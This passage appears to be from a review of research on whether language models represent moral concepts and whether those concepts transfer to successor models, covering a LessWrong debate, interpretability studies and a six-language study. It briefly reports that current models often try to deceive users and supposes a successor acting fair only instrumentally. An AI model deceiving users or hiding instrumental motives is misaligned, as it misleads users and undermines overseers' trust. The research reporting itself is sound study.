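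Commenters questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. One argued that wings evolved several times because the laws of physics allow flight, so convergent wings and the physics of flight are parts of the same phenomenon. Another argued that the relevant pressures to predict well and to save time and memory are almost universal, but guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably converge on the human concept of "good". A third suggested that this concept reflects the evolution of primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, human cultures might share it, while intelligent insects living in colonies might not.

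Which hypothesis is correct may not matter much for a goal about trees, because almost any successor that works outdoors will meet the conditions for learning "tree". It matters more for a goal about fairness if developers train the successor with less human text and more reinforcement learning, because the convergent view then gives more reason to expect the successor's concept of fairness to change.

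### Have language models grasped what is good?

Two AI researchers, davidad and Gabriel Alfour, argued about this question in *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange on LessWrong. According to davidad, frontier language models came to grasp a natural abstraction of Good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The most efficient way to become good at strategy, davidad argued, turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent.

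Alfour replied that no human or AI has discovered such an abstraction. If morality were like calculating integrals, there would be a standard definition and classes of solved problems, but people still disagree about abortion and eugenics. Language models also give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. davidad answered that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and suggested that the rule of law and the right to life are similar early successes.

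Much of davidad's confidence came from long conversations with language models, which Alfour considered poor evidence because people adapt to whatever they talk to. Both agreed, however, that current models often try to deceive their users, and davidad accepted that models do not reliably act on the concept of Good, even though he thought they had grasped it. A commenter on the convergence essay made a similar point about people, who understand both egoism and altruism without being fully egoistic or fully altruistic.

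### Moral concepts inside language models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five values of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven models before and after training to follow instructions, 14 in all. For each value, they computed a direction by taking the model's average internal activity on scenarios about that value and subtracting its average on other scenarios. They then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled.

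In the seven original models, the directions separated posts about a value from baseline posts about ordinary social norms for all 35 combinations of model and value. The average separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Some of these differences are small. The minimum reported for every combination is only that a post about the value outscored a baseline post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figures also come from the layer with the best separation, which tends to raise them. Still, in 68 of 70 cases, pushing a model along one of these directions steadily changed its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected.

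Instruction training affected the models differently. At the layer where the original model had done best, the separation for care rose by 0.35 in one Llama model, while a Qwen model's separation fell for all five values. Comparing a model before and after instruction training is close to comparing a predecessor with its successor, although choosing the original's best layer makes a fall more likely. Yu and colleagues found the directions separately in each model and did not transfer any between models.

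A direction that affects moral answers may not be specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested this with 227 pairs of short phrases that differed in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, while others concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The test focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. In each of 14 models, the researchers copied the output of individual heads from one phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

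The ten heads that most affected moral verdicts in each model were about as important for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Many internal features that seemed to detect morality mostly detected the word "morally". The models could tell the norms apart, and when asked which norm a pair involved, they favoured the human raters' answer 81–92% of the time. But in seven of eight models, removing the information about which norm applied weakened moral verdicts by only 2–11%. A developer who carried one of these features into a successor might therefore transfer general approval, or sensitivity to one word, instead of a moral concept. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports a similar problem in many models, where removing a direction for moral value also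 changed how the models treated good grammar and high prices.

Drawing the same boundary as people is a stricter test. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions. People consider a killing a more typical case of harm than a slap. The researchers tested whether actions that people rated as more typical also produced activity in the model that was closer to its average for the most typical cases. Even at the best layer, the rank correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

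They also found that 18 of the 23 models represented care and harm in similar directions, and interpreted this as a failure to separate virtue from vice. The similarity may show only that both concepts concern suffering. If a model represents care as (5, 1) and harm as (5, −1), their cosine similarity is 24/26, or about 0.92, but the sign of the second number still distinguishes them. The weak match with human ratings of typicality is better evidence that models and people draw moral boundaries differently.

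Correct answers did not imply human-like categories. When Li and colleagues trained four models to give the human judgements, accuracy rose to 69–78%, but the match between the models' internal similarities and human ones stayed at about 0.05. Training the internal similarities directly raised the match to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the answers little or not at all. A predecessor and successor could therefore get the same score on a moral test while arranging the cases very differently. The study compared each model with people but did not match moral concepts between models.

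### One model in six languages

A single model can draw a moral boundary in different places depending on the language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 models in six languages whether actions were permissible. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers in each language with judgements from speakers of that language. The average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

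Low scores could come from a poor grasp of the language as well as from a different moral boundary. The models' reasoning varied less across languages than their verdicts. The best-performing model's explanations used utilitarian arguments most often in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were most common. On translated dilemmas, language about care predicted in four of the six languages that models would call an action permissible. On the dilemmas with native judgements, the importance of care to the people concerned did not predict the models' decisions in any language. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes the judgements more than the moral abstractions behind them.

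*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) also suggests that some of the representation is shared across languages. Steering vectors for social values, learned from Chinese data, improved a model's scores on tests in five other languages. Like Farid's study, this compares languages rather than the concepts of different models. Differences between languages still matter for successors, because a developer who matched two systems' concepts of fairness in English could find that the concepts differ in Hindi.

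### Comparing value concepts between models

A search of the literature up to November 2026 found no study that took a moral concept from one model and tested which cases another model applies it to. In the closest experiments, Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models, and Murphy and Brostow transferred directions for individual words. Both measured whether a direction still worked, which is closer to testing whether the second model represents the concept than whether it applies the concept to the same cases.

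Another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows that the same label can cover different things in different models. For each model, they built directions for questions it would fail to answer correctly. In Qwen, 92% of these failures were abstentions and the rest were wrong answers, but in Gemma only 68% were abstentions. A direction for "unfair" could similarly stand mostly for unequal pay in one model and mostly for favouritism in another.

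To test a value concept, developers could fit a rotation between the two models on ordinary words, as Murphy and Brostow did, and use it to carry over the predecessor's direction for fairness. They could then check how each model ranks bonuses of $500 each for the two warehouse workers against bonuses of $600 and $400. Examples about manners and prudence, like those of Liga and colleagues, would show whether the direction represented fairness or only approval. Repeating the test in several languages would show whether the match depended on English.

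Even a perfect match would not show whether the successor values fairness or pays fairly only to prevent strikes. To find out, developers would have to run a simulation in which strikes cost the successor little and see whether it still paid workers fairly.
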